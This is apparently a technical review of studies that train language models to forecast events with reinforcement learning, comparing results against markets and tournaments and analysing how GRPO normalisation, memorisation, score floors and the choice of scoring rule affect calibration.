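Without safeguards, both forms of GRPO caused problems that an average score doesn't reveal. Standard GRPO uses a normalisation that shrinks the large penalties for confident errors, and 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. One forecast gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, in an answer that described this as extremely unlikely. Without the normalisation, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the text became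 less coherent. An answer about the American footballer Patrick Mahomes switched back and forth between English and Chinese, and others broke off mid-word.

For the run with 100,000 extra questions, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for non-English passages, nonsense and missing explanations. These penalties do not depend on the forecast probability, so they preserve the incentive to give honest probabilities. Gibberish became rarer but did not disappear, and 13% of forecasts were extreme.

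During training, a missing forecast received a reward of −1, the worst possible, which pushes the model to always give a number. In the evaluation, it received a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. This is lenient, but it keeps a few formatting errors from dominating a comparison of forecasting ability.

Eleven times as many training questions helped surprisingly little. The Brier score of a single ReMax forecast went from 0.197 to 0.195, a difference that could easily be chance. Averaging seven forecasts brought it to 0.193. The first version of the paper compares this average with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and with Polymarket's prices at the time of each forecast:

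| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, average of seven | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.197 | 0.050 |
| o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Untrained model | 0.214 | 0.118 |

The difference between ReMax and o1 is statistically significant in calibration but not in Brier score. Training cut the model's ECE by almost two thirds and made it as well calibrated as the market, but closed only about 40% of the gap to the market in Brier score. Since the two are equally calibrated, the remaining gap must be mostly in discrimination, meaning that traders were better at telling which events would happen. On the smaller test set of the published version, the average of seven has a Brier score of 0.190, and Turtel and colleagues conclude that it outperforms much larger frontier models.

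They also simulated betting. If the model's forecast was above the market price, it bought one share of Yes, which pays a dollar if the event happens. If the forecast was below the price, it bought No. Each purchase cost one cent more than the quoted price, to stand in for fees. Betting on every question in the published version's test set, ReMax made $52 on an outlay of $433, and modified GRPO made $54 on $428. (The first version reported $127 for ReMax and $92 for o1, on the larger test set and with a rule that skipped bets with a small expected advantage.)

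A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still make money from it if it is more accurate on some questions. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. The simulation assumes that a share was always for sale at the last quoted price, which is doubtful in a thinly traded market. Any later information that the date filter missed would also inflate the simulated profit. Turtel and colleagues do not present the result as an estimate of what the model would earn in real financial markets.

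### Generated questions and a separate judge

*Future-as-Label* does not use markets during training. A language model writes questions from news articles, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later articles and decides how each event turned out. Turtel and colleagues call this second model the resolver. It never sees the forecasts, so the model being trained cannot learn to influence its decisions or exploit its mistakes, which only add noise to the outcomes. The researchers discard questions that the resolver can't settle with confidence. This may bias the sample towards events that are clearly reported in the news, since it is often harder to document that something did not happen.

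The model, Qwen3-32B, made four forecasts per question and received the log score as its reward. The program limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the penalty finite, so the worst possible reward was about −6.9. The tests used 500 generated questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
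|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

These gains are much larger than those in the earlier study, partly because the untrained model scored so low. Its log score on the Metaculus questions was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 for always answering 50%. Training raised it to −0.574. The gain on questions written by other people is good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of its own question generator.

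Calibration carried over less well than accuracy, with an ECE of 0.104 on the Metaculus questions and 0.060 on the generated ones. Part of each figure is noise, because with ten bins of only 30 to 50 questions each, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.05. The trained model was therefore close to calibrated on questions like those it had trained on, and somewhat miscalibrated on the Metaculus questions.

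### What prepared research adds

The company Mantic used a larger model and much better evidence. It described the experiment in March 2026 in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines. Both companies benefit from a good result, since Mantic builds forecasting systems and Thinking Machines offers the training service, Tinker.

Mantic's system has two phases. Research agents first gather information on a question and summarise it in a prompt. For a question on whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they might look for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean and statements by President Trump. A second model then makes the forecast. Mantic trained only this second model, and it prepared all the research beforehand. (Letting the model search during training is a different and harder problem.)

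The second model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each a weight, instead of stating a probability directly. A tool then calculates the probability that the event happens before the deadline. Suppose the model gives 30% weight to a crisis in which an attack before the deadline is 80% likely, and 70% weight to a stalemate in which it is 10% likely. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

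The training set held about 10,000 generated questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?". The model was gpt-oss-120b, and the method was GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation, with eight rollouts per question. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the log score. It tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025, using Metaculus's baseline score. This is a log score rescaled so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100:

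$$\text{baseline score} = 100\,\big(1+\log_2 p_{\text{outcome}}\big),$$

where $p_{\text{outcome}}$ is the probability given to what happened. Training raised the average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models in the comparison. In terms of probabilities, the geometric mean of $p_{\text{outcome}}$ rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Much of the score takes no skill, because giving every question the 18.8% base rate of the previous tournament would have earned 22.3.

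Training added 7 points with the prepared research and the scenario tool but only 3 without them, plausibly because a model with little evidence can mostly learn to be more cautious, while a model with good evidence can also learn how to weigh it. The trained model without the research and tool never caught up with the untrained model that had them. Evidence and tools were therefore worth more than training, as retrieval had been for Halawi and colleagues in 2024.

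The trained model was also useful when combined with other models. The best mixture of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, because its errors differed from theirs. However, Thinking Machines doesn't mention choosing the mixture on separate questions from those used to score it, so the mixture's advantage may be partly luck.

This design protects less well against leakage than those of the other studies. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test tournament, so some training prompts contained news from months after the test questions had resolved. The post also does not explain how the research agents kept later pages out of their summaries. It is hard to say how much of the 7-point gain this could explain. The general models in the comparison had no such training, so it does not affect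 them. The post gives no calibration error.

### Training on prices instead of outcomes

Single outcomes are noisy, and Levy tried to measure how much this noise hinders training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from the true answers. A second learned from simulated events. For example, an answer of 30 became 100 with a probability of 30%, and otherwise 0. A third received rewards only for correct formatting. After 512 problems, the first copy gave the true answer 75% of the time and the third about 67%. The second averaged 65% over several runs, so with this few examples, training on simulated outcomes usually worked worse than rewarding only correct formatting.

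Levy therefore trained on open questions with the market price as the target. If $m$ is the price and $p$ the forecast, the reward is

$$m\log p+(1-m)\log(1-p),$$

which is the expected log score if the price is the true probability. It is highest at $p=m$, and no luck is involved. The questions were the 512 Polymarket markets with the most trading, each with a short news summary from another AI system. On the last 128 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters ended at −0.31 and −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model with no such training, had −0.62.

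Model size made no clear difference after training, which Levy attributes to the summaries, because they limited the information available to every model. One summary included the false conclusion that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire had resolved Yes, and the trained model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%. Another possible reason is that the trained models had little room left to improve, because the maximum reward is below zero. If every price were 10%, for example, a model that copied the prices perfectly would still get only −0.33.

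A model trained to match market prices can at best become as good as the market, and it will copy the market's mistakes. Levy did not test the forecasts against outcomes, so their calibration is unknown. The prices were well calibrated in the study by Turtel and colleagues, which is some reassurance.

Several other attempts failed. Levy first trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions, with up to five look-ups in old versions of Wikipedia, but the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Evolving better prompts instead of changing the model's parameters barely affected performance. Longer news summaries helped the trained models somewhat, but they helped Claude much more.

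Levy originally thought that training on resolved questions failed because the outcomes were noisy. But according to a note added in October 2026, those experiments used standard GRPO, and Levy now believes that its standard-deviation normalisation weakened the outcome-based results. Other groups have trained successfully on outcomes, with thousands of questions and without the normalisation, so Levy's failure was probably due more to the set-up than to outcomes being a poor training signal. The note also reports that eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the current market price or something close to it, too few to explain the lead over Claude.

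### Trained forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans, but it is unclear how much of this comes from training on resolved questions. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reports that its model Foresight-v3 ranked fourth in early July on ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions that are still open when they answer. The model scored 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the median superforecaster. Epoch AI explains that a score of 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess and 100 to perfection. The result is impressive for a model that runs on a single GPU, but the company does not describe how it trained Foresight-v3.

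Cassi AI's system leads the AI ranking, and as far as outsiders can tell, it does so using other methods. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, describes the system as a pipeline that searches for news, filters it and combines forecasts from several models. Another company, Torchcast, led a preliminary ranking with a mixture of commercial models and models it had trained itself.

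One weakness of ForecastBench's comparison with humans is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts their scores statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with a fixed record of past human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

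Live tournaments avoid this problem because humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In the spring of 2026, according to Metaculus, Mantic's bot came fourth among 173. The winner used commercial models with several research tools, according to its maker. Metaculus also entered general models with one fixed prompt and a news summary, and for the first time none of them reached the top ten. On the 99 questions that professional forecasters also answered, Mantic's bot ranked below all ten professionals. According to Wilson, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer tournament, but the change in the bot team's score against the professionals since the spring was too small to be statistically significant. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, a bot called laertes was first on 20 August and Mantic's was fifth, according to *Tetlock Among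 the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, one of Mantic's competitors.

Tournament rankings do not isolate the effect of training, because the leading systems also differ in how they search, which models they use and how they combine forecasts. Mantic beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup before it used any fine-tuned model. Metaculus surveyed bot makers in the spring and tested whether 33 features of their systems were linked to performance, but fine-tuning was not one of them. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised forecasting systems are only about six months ahead of general models. Better research and tools could account for much of that lead.

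A fairer test of training would give every model the same evidence. Lightning Rod Labs did this with its newer model, Foresight V4, on Polymarket questions that resolved in the first quarter of 2026. It reports that Foresight V4 was more accurate than every frontier model. But the company selected the questions and ran the comparison itself, and frontier models have kept improving since.

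## Why can an honest scoring rule still produce overconfident forecasts?

A model trained on a strictly proper reward can still become highly overconfident. Such a reward guarantees only that the honest forecast has the highest expected reward. For training to find that forecast, the updates must on average follow the gradient of the expected reward. Standard GRPO breaks this condition by dividing the rewards by their standard deviation.

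### How a division reverses the incentive

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model writes two rollouts, one forecasting 0.7 and the other 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline, which here is the mean of the two rewards.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
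| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The overconfident forecast earns 0.04 less on average, so its average advantage is negative and training should make it less likely. But standard GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the two rewards, which is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. The overconfident forecast's advantage is then +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%. This averages to +0.4, so training makes the forecast more likely.

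With two rollouts, the division preserves only which forecast came closer to the outcome. GRPO therefore has the same bias towards overconfidence as the earlier DPO method, which ranked pairs of forecasts. Dividing by 0.04 after a Yes and by 0.16 after a No gives a Yes four times the weight of a No. An undivided Brier reward would produce the same update if the event's probability were 4 × 0.7 / (4 × 0.7 + 0.3), or about 0.90.

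### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

Bereket and Leskovec derived the bias for larger groups. Let $q$ be the true probability and $r(p,y)$ the reward for forecast $p$ when the outcome is $y$. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average rewards of the model's rollouts when the event does and does not happen. The true advantage of a forecast is then

$$A(p)=q\,\big[r(p,1)-\mu_1\big]+(1-q)\,\big[r(p,0)-\mu_0\big].$$

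If GRPO only subtracts the mean reward of its $G$ rollouts, the expected advantage is $(1-1/G)\,A(p)$. The other rollouts' rewards don't change the average update, because they don't depend on the rollout being scored. But the mean also includes that rollout's own reward, with weight $1/G$, so subtracting the mean shrinks the advantage slightly. With eight rollouts, the advantage is multiplied by 7/8, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate. RLOO avoids this shrinkage by leaving the rollout's own reward out of the baseline.

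The standard deviation is different because it depends on the outcome. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards when the event does and does not happen. For large groups, the expected advantage is approximately

$$\frac{q}{\sigma_1}\big[r(p,1)-\mu_1\big]+\frac{1-q}{\sigma_0}\big[r(p,0)-\mu_0\big].$$

The two outcomes no longer have the weights $q$ and $1-q$. If the rollouts cluster above 0.5, their rewards vary less when the event happens than when it doesn't, so $\sigma_1$ is smaller than $\sigma_0$ and the event gets too much weight.

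We can work out how much too much. When the rollouts cluster tightly around a forecast $\bar p$, each standard deviation is proportional to the slope of the reward at that point. For the Brier reward the slopes are $2(1-\bar p)$ and $2\bar p$ in size, so $\sigma_1/\sigma_0=(1-\bar p)/\bar p$. The log score gives the same ratio. In fact any smooth strictly proper score must, since otherwise its expected value would not peak at the honest report. The division therefore pulls forecasts towards a probability $t$ whose odds are

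$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

Training pulls an honest forecast of 0.7 towards 0.84. At 0.84 it pulls the forecast towards 0.93, and at 0.93 towards 0.97, so the forecasts drift towards certainty. For a fair coin, the first factor is 1 and $t$ equals $\bar p$, so a model forecasting 0.8 for heads gets no correction.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback in simulations with groups of 1,000 forecasts and a true probability of 0.7. The division caused almost no bias when the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. It exaggerated the advantage of overconfident forecasts when the forecasts peaked near 0.7, and did so much more when they were already close to 1. The pattern was similar for the log score and the Brier score. They expected it to hold for strictly proper scores in general but did not prove it. The slope argument supports this expectation,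 at least for tightly clustered rollouts.

### Two experiments

The synthetic experiment had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability of Yes. In place of a language model, it used a table of adjustable numbers that determined how often each forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 was given in each category. The reward was the log score. Because the true probabilities were known and the model was so simple, any miscalibration had to come from the training method.

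The other experiment used real data from CRISPR screening, in which researchers use a gene-editing tool to turn down one gene at a time and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to forecast whether turning down a given gene would have a strong effect on a given pattern of activity. In half of the examples, the effect was strong. The test questions were about genes that the model had not seen turned down in training.

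| Method | ECE, synthetic | AUC, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUC, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In the synthetic experiment, standard GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The ECE of 0.239 is about what this collapse should produce, because the categories above one half have an average probability of around 0.75, which is 0.24 below the forecast of 0.99. The collapse also hurt discrimination, because a category at 55% and one at 95% got the same forecast.

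Accuracy, however, hardly changed, and was 0.75 for all four methods on the synthetic data. Accuracy measures only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, and the division mostly pushes forecasts further from 50% without changing their side. A research group that monitored only accuracy could easily miss the overconfidence.

PPO and GRPO clip their updates to limit how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. Clipping makes the updates depart from the true gradient, so it could also cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec ruled this out by repeating the synthetic experiment with ten updates per batch and very tight clipping. Standard GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239, and the other methods' ECE never rose above 0.008.

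The CRISPR comparison is slightly unfair to standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three methods at their best validation reward, which came after 15 passes through the data. They evaluated standard GRPO at the same point, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Its ECE of 0.292 therefore reflects training that continued past that decline, and stopping earlier might have given a better-calibrated model.

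Turtel and colleagues' results on Polymarket questions fit this pattern. Standard GRPO produced extreme forecasts, which became much rarer without the division.

### More than two outcomes

Many forecasting questions have several possible answers, such as which candidate will win an election. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to such questions in *ALPHABET*, while training AlphaBet, a model that searches for news itself before forecasting. They proved that subtracting the group mean still only multiplies the average update by $1-1/G$, for any number of outcomes and any group size $G$ above one.

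Suppose that on the evidence found, outcome $k$ has probability $q(k)$, and that the rollouts' scores have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ if $k$ happens. With the division, the update for very large groups points towards a "tilted" target instead of $q$:

$$\tilde q(k)=\frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)} .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The tilted target equals the true probabilities only if all the standard deviations are equal. It also changes with the model, so training has no fixed goal.

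Ye and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on large groups. Multiplying the reward by four whenever the event happens makes it improper, because the best report for an event with a probability of 0.7 becomes about 0.90. But the standard deviation also becomes four times as large, so the advantages after GRPO's division are exactly the same as before (if $\epsilon$ is zero). GRPO therefore produces the same advantages from a proper score as from many improper ones.

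The tilt doesn't always cause overconfidence. It sharpens the forecast if the more probable outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but it can also flatten it. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rollouts forecast about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and disagree mainly about the first candidate. With the Brier score, the three standard deviations are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, and the tilted target is 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. The forecast for the first candidate is already about equal to its tilted target, so the update doesn't raise it toward the true chance of 0.5.

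The same thing can happen on a yes-or-no question if the model starts on the wrong side of 0.5. If the true probability is 0.7 and the rollouts cluster around 0.4, training pulls them only towards 0.61. Once the forecasts cross 0.5, the division makes them too extreme instead. The error therefore depends on where the model starts and how long it trains.

To test this, Ye and colleagues trained four versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. They used two rewards, each with and without the division, and compared the versions on 3,188 forecasts at the same point in training. The Brier scores here are on the original scale, from 0 to 2.

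| Reward | Division | Unusable forecasts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The division made both scores worse with either reward. With the log reward, it left the model worse than before training (0.731) and slightly worse than a forecaster who gives every option the same probability (0.771). About half of the difference between the two Brier-reward versions comes from unusable answers, which get the worst possible score. Almost all of the difference between the two log-reward versions comes from the probabilities themselves.

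When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were usable in both versions, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Murphy's decomposition showed that the loss was mostly in reliability, with little change in resolution, and the forecasts were too sharp. The CRISPR experiment showed the same pattern, but this model was much larger and the events were real. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so repeated runs would make the result more certain.

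The proof assumes that all rollouts in a group have the same evidence, but AlphaBet's rollouts each run their own searches and may read different articles. The formula therefore describes only how the division distorts the final step from evidence to probability.

The purpose of the division is to keep the size of the updates steady from question to question, and it does little harm in mathematics, where the right answer is fixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise, and concludes that the division hurts when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments on general writing tasks, with rewards from a learned judge, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the text. When rewards were rare but free of noise, removing it made little difference.

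Forecasting has the same weakness. If two rollouts forecast 0.70 and 0.71, one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, just as they would if they had forecast 0.2 and 0.9. But the noise in forecasting is different because one lucky or unlucky outcome affects every rollout in the group, and this shared luck produces the tilt toward overconfidence.

### Memorised outcomes

Experiments have isolated the effect of the division. The other suspected causes of overconfidence are supported mostly by argument, and memorisation is the most plausible of them.

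Suppose a training set has 100 questions about events with a probability of 0.7, of which 70 happened. A model that can't tell the questions apart does best by forecasting 0.7 every time, for a Brier score of 0.21. But a model that recognises each question from an earlier pass can forecast 1 for the 70 and 0 for the other 30, for a perfect score of 0. Memorising earns the highest reward on these questions, so the gradient correctly reinforces it, but it doesn't help on new questions. If the model has learned to forecast 1 every time, its Brier score on similar new questions will be 0.30.

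Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that repeated passes of training on outcomes can eventually push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. They take such forecasts as a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly, and suggest remedies such as stopping training early. Their evidence is weak. They cite Turtel and colleagues' study of Polymarket questions, in which the policy-gradient methods trained the model on each question only once. The most extreme forecasts in that study came from standard GRPO, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards explains them better than repeated passes do.

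Turtel and colleagues report that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, but give no figures. In Bereket and Leskovec's CRISPR experiment, however, models trained without the division still had an ECE of 0.04 or less on new genes after about 15 passes over roughly 6,000 questions, each with a single recorded outcome. One likely reason is that a policy gradient memorises slowly, since each rollout provides only one number to learn from.

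This doesn't make repetition safe in general. The distinctive wording of news questions is easier to recognise than a list of gene names, and larger models memorise more easily. There may also be little to gain from extra passes. In the two-pass recipe from Thinking Machines, most of the improvement came in the first pass. Turtel and colleagues used less than one full pass in their comparison of scoring rules, training on at most 6,400 of their 7,076 questions.

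A related problem is that many questions have few others like them. A US presidential election takes place only every four years, and its outcome is weak evidence of whether 60% or 80% was the right forecast. Lee and colleagues argue that the best training target depends on how many similar events there are. When there are few, a market price is closer to the true probability than a bare 0 or 1. As the number grows, the luck in the outcomes averages out, while any systematic error in the prices remains. For example, if the true probability is 0.7 and market prices are always off by 0.05, the average outcome becomes a better estimate than the price after about 84 events.

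Lee and colleagues also suggest using a market price from some time after the forecast date but before the event resolves. By then some of the uncertainty is gone, but the price does not yet reflect the last chance events that affect the outcome. They support this suggestion with simulations, but not with results from a trained forecaster.

Luck can matter a lot in a small training set. Levy's arithmetic experiment replaced the true answers with simulated events, and two runs differed in the random outcomes. One ended close to the model trained on the true answers, and the other ended close to the model that had learned only the format. Both used standard GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation of rewards may have increased the effect of luck. The experiment measured accuracy, so it shows that noisy outcomes can slow learning but not that they cause overconfidence.

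### Floors under the log score

To keep the log score finite, training programs set a floor, commonly 0.001, but a small difference in how they do so matters.

Ye and colleagues apply the floor only to the probability of the outcome that happened, so the score becomes $\log\max\{p(y),\,0.001\}$. They prove that this score is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.0005. If the event happens, forecasts of 0 and 0.0005 get the same penalty because the floor raises both to 0.001. If it doesn't happen, only the forecast of 0 gets a perfect score. Forecasting 0 therefore has a higher expected score than forecasting the true probability.

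The incentive to exaggerate also applies to true probabilities above the floor, up to about 0.0027, but the gain is never more than about 0.001 per question, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores −0.69. The floor therefore cannot explain why a model answers 95% when it should answer 70%. It also cannot explain the difference between Ye and colleagues' two log-reward versions, since both had the same floor.

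In their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues clip each forecast to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring it. A forecast of 0 then gets the same score as 0.001, so the model neither gains nor loses by rounding down. The score is therefore still proper, but no longer strictly proper. They point out that clipping penalises overconfidence at the low end less than the original log score would.

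### Penalties and other additions to the reward

Sometimes a rollout contains no valid probability but must still be given a reward. Ye and colleagues prove that a format penalty leaves the best forecast unchanged, provided that some model can both forecast as well as possible and follow the format. The proof covers only the end point of training. During training, one invalid answer can lower the group's mean reward so much that every valid forecast, even a bad one, has a positive advantage.

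A fixed penalty that is too mild can also encourage a model not to answer. Suppose a missing answer earns −0.25 under the Brier reward, the same as a forecast of 50%. An honest forecaster never does worse than this on average, but an overconfident one may, and could improve its reward by not answering. Most projects avoid this by penalizing an invalid answer at least as heavily as the worst valid one. Turtel and colleagues use −1 for the Brier reward and −8 for the log reward, whose worst valid value is about −6.9. They note that these penalties differ in strength relative to the rest of the group, but they don't expect this to affect their comparison much because at most 0.27% of test answers were invalid.

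Many training setups also add a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it trades forecast quality against closeness to a model that may be badly calibrated. But a small penalty seems to do little harm. Bereket and Leskovec used one in the CRISPR experiment, and their models were still well calibrated without the division.

The software can also bias the gradient. The program that generates the rollouts and the program that updates the model may calculate different probabilities for the same text, as Mantic explains in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic corrected for this by reweighting the advantages. It says the mismatch makes training unstable, but it did not measure whether the mismatch affects calibration.

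Some additions are meant to prevent overconfidence and can cause the opposite error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent in text-based games to state its confidence $c$ that it would complete its task. In one version, the reward was a Brier score plus $0.1\times 4c(1-c)$, a bonus that is largest at 50% and is meant to keep confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. If the true probability of success is $q$, the best report is now

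$$c=\frac{q+0.2}{1.4}.$$

Under the formula, an agent certain to fail should report 14%, and one with a 90% chance of success should report 79%. In the household game ALFWorld, only 5.7% of the agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, and the formula turns that probability into 18%. The version that rewarded closeness to 50% had an ECE of 0.115 over all steps, compared with 0.419 for the untrained agent. A version that instead rewarded differences from the group's average confidence had an ECE of 0.054. Hathidara didn't train the agent in live play with the Brier score alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the bonus.

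## Does it matter which proper scoring rule is the reward?

Once GRPO no longer divides by the standard deviation, the size of each update depends on the scoring rule. All strictly proper scores have the same best forecast, but they differ in how heavily they penalize each error. Training stops before the forecasts are perfect, so the choice of rule can affect which errors remain.

### What each rule penalises

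If an event happens, various forecasts earn these rewards:

| Forecast | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | −0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | −6.91 |

If an event happens, lowering its forecast probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.17 to the Brier penalty but doubles the log penalty. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so lowering the forecast further to 0.001 adds almost nothing. The log penalty grows by another 2.3 each time the probability falls by a factor of ten.

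Training responds to the average over both outcomes. If the true probability is $q$, the expected reward of any smooth proper score $S$ changes with the forecast $p$ as

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(p,y)\big]=w(p)\,(q-p).$$

The factor $q-p$ always points towards the true probability. The weight $w(p)$ sets how strongly the reward pushes the forecast in that direction, and it is the only difference between the rules that affects training. The Brier score's weight is 2 everywhere, while the log score's is $1/(p(1-p))$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Under the log score, forecasting 1% for a 5% event therefore loses about 13 times as much expected reward as forecasting 46% for a 50% event, whereas the two losses are equal under the Brier score.

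The *spherical score* is

$$S(p,y)=\frac{yp+(1-y)(1-p)}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}} .$$

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the spherical score as a cosine similarity between the list of forecast probabilities and the actual outcome. The score runs from 0 to 1, and its weight is almost three times as large at a forecast probability of 0.5 as at 0 or 1.

The *beta family*, which Andreas Buja and colleagues introduced in 2005, starts from the weight and builds the score from it:

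$$S(p,y)=-y\int_p^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc-(1-y)\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad w(c)=\frac{c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)} .$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the weights integrate to one. Beta(1,1) is the Brier score up to a constant factor. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight at 12.5% and penalises certainty that an event won't happen up to four times as heavily as certainty that it will. Beta(8,8) concentrates on forecasts near 50%.

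| Rule | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 101 | 11 | 4 |
| Spherical | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.7 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | 0.002 | 3.1 |

Each row's scale is arbitrary, so values can only be compared within a row. Under Beta(8,8), the pull on a forecast of 0.1 is more than a thousand times weaker than on an equally wrong forecast of 0.5.

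With more than two outcomes, the rules also differ in which probabilities affect the score. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. If a forecaster gave the winner of a three-candidate election a probability of 0.5, the log score is the same however the remaining 0.5 was divided between the two losers. The original Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.375 if the remainder was split evenly and 0.5 if it all went to one loser.

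### Cautious errors, extreme errors and noise

An uneven weight penalizes some errors less than others of the same size. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied this in models that answer questions and state their confidence. They ranked eight rewards by how lightly they penalize overconfidence compared with underconfidence, and trained three small models with them. The models generally leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as predicted, except for one that often broke the answer format.

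When an event's true probability is 0.3, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4 are equally far off, and each has an expected Brier penalty of 0.010 relative to a forecast of 0.3. Under the log score, the penalty is 0.028 for the more extreme forecast, 0.2, and 0.022 for the more cautious one, 0.4. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty for 0.4 is almost six times the penalty for 0.2. If training leaves some error, we would expect forecasts trained with the log score to be slightly too cautious and those trained with Beta(8,8) to be too extreme.

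The weight also scales the noise from the outcome. For an honest forecast $p$, the slope of the reward is $w(p)(1-p)$ if the event happens and $-w(p)p$ if it doesn't, so it has mean zero and variance $w(p)^2p(1-p)$. When the forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.01, this variance falls from 1 to 0.04 under the Brier score and rises from 4 to 101 under the log score.

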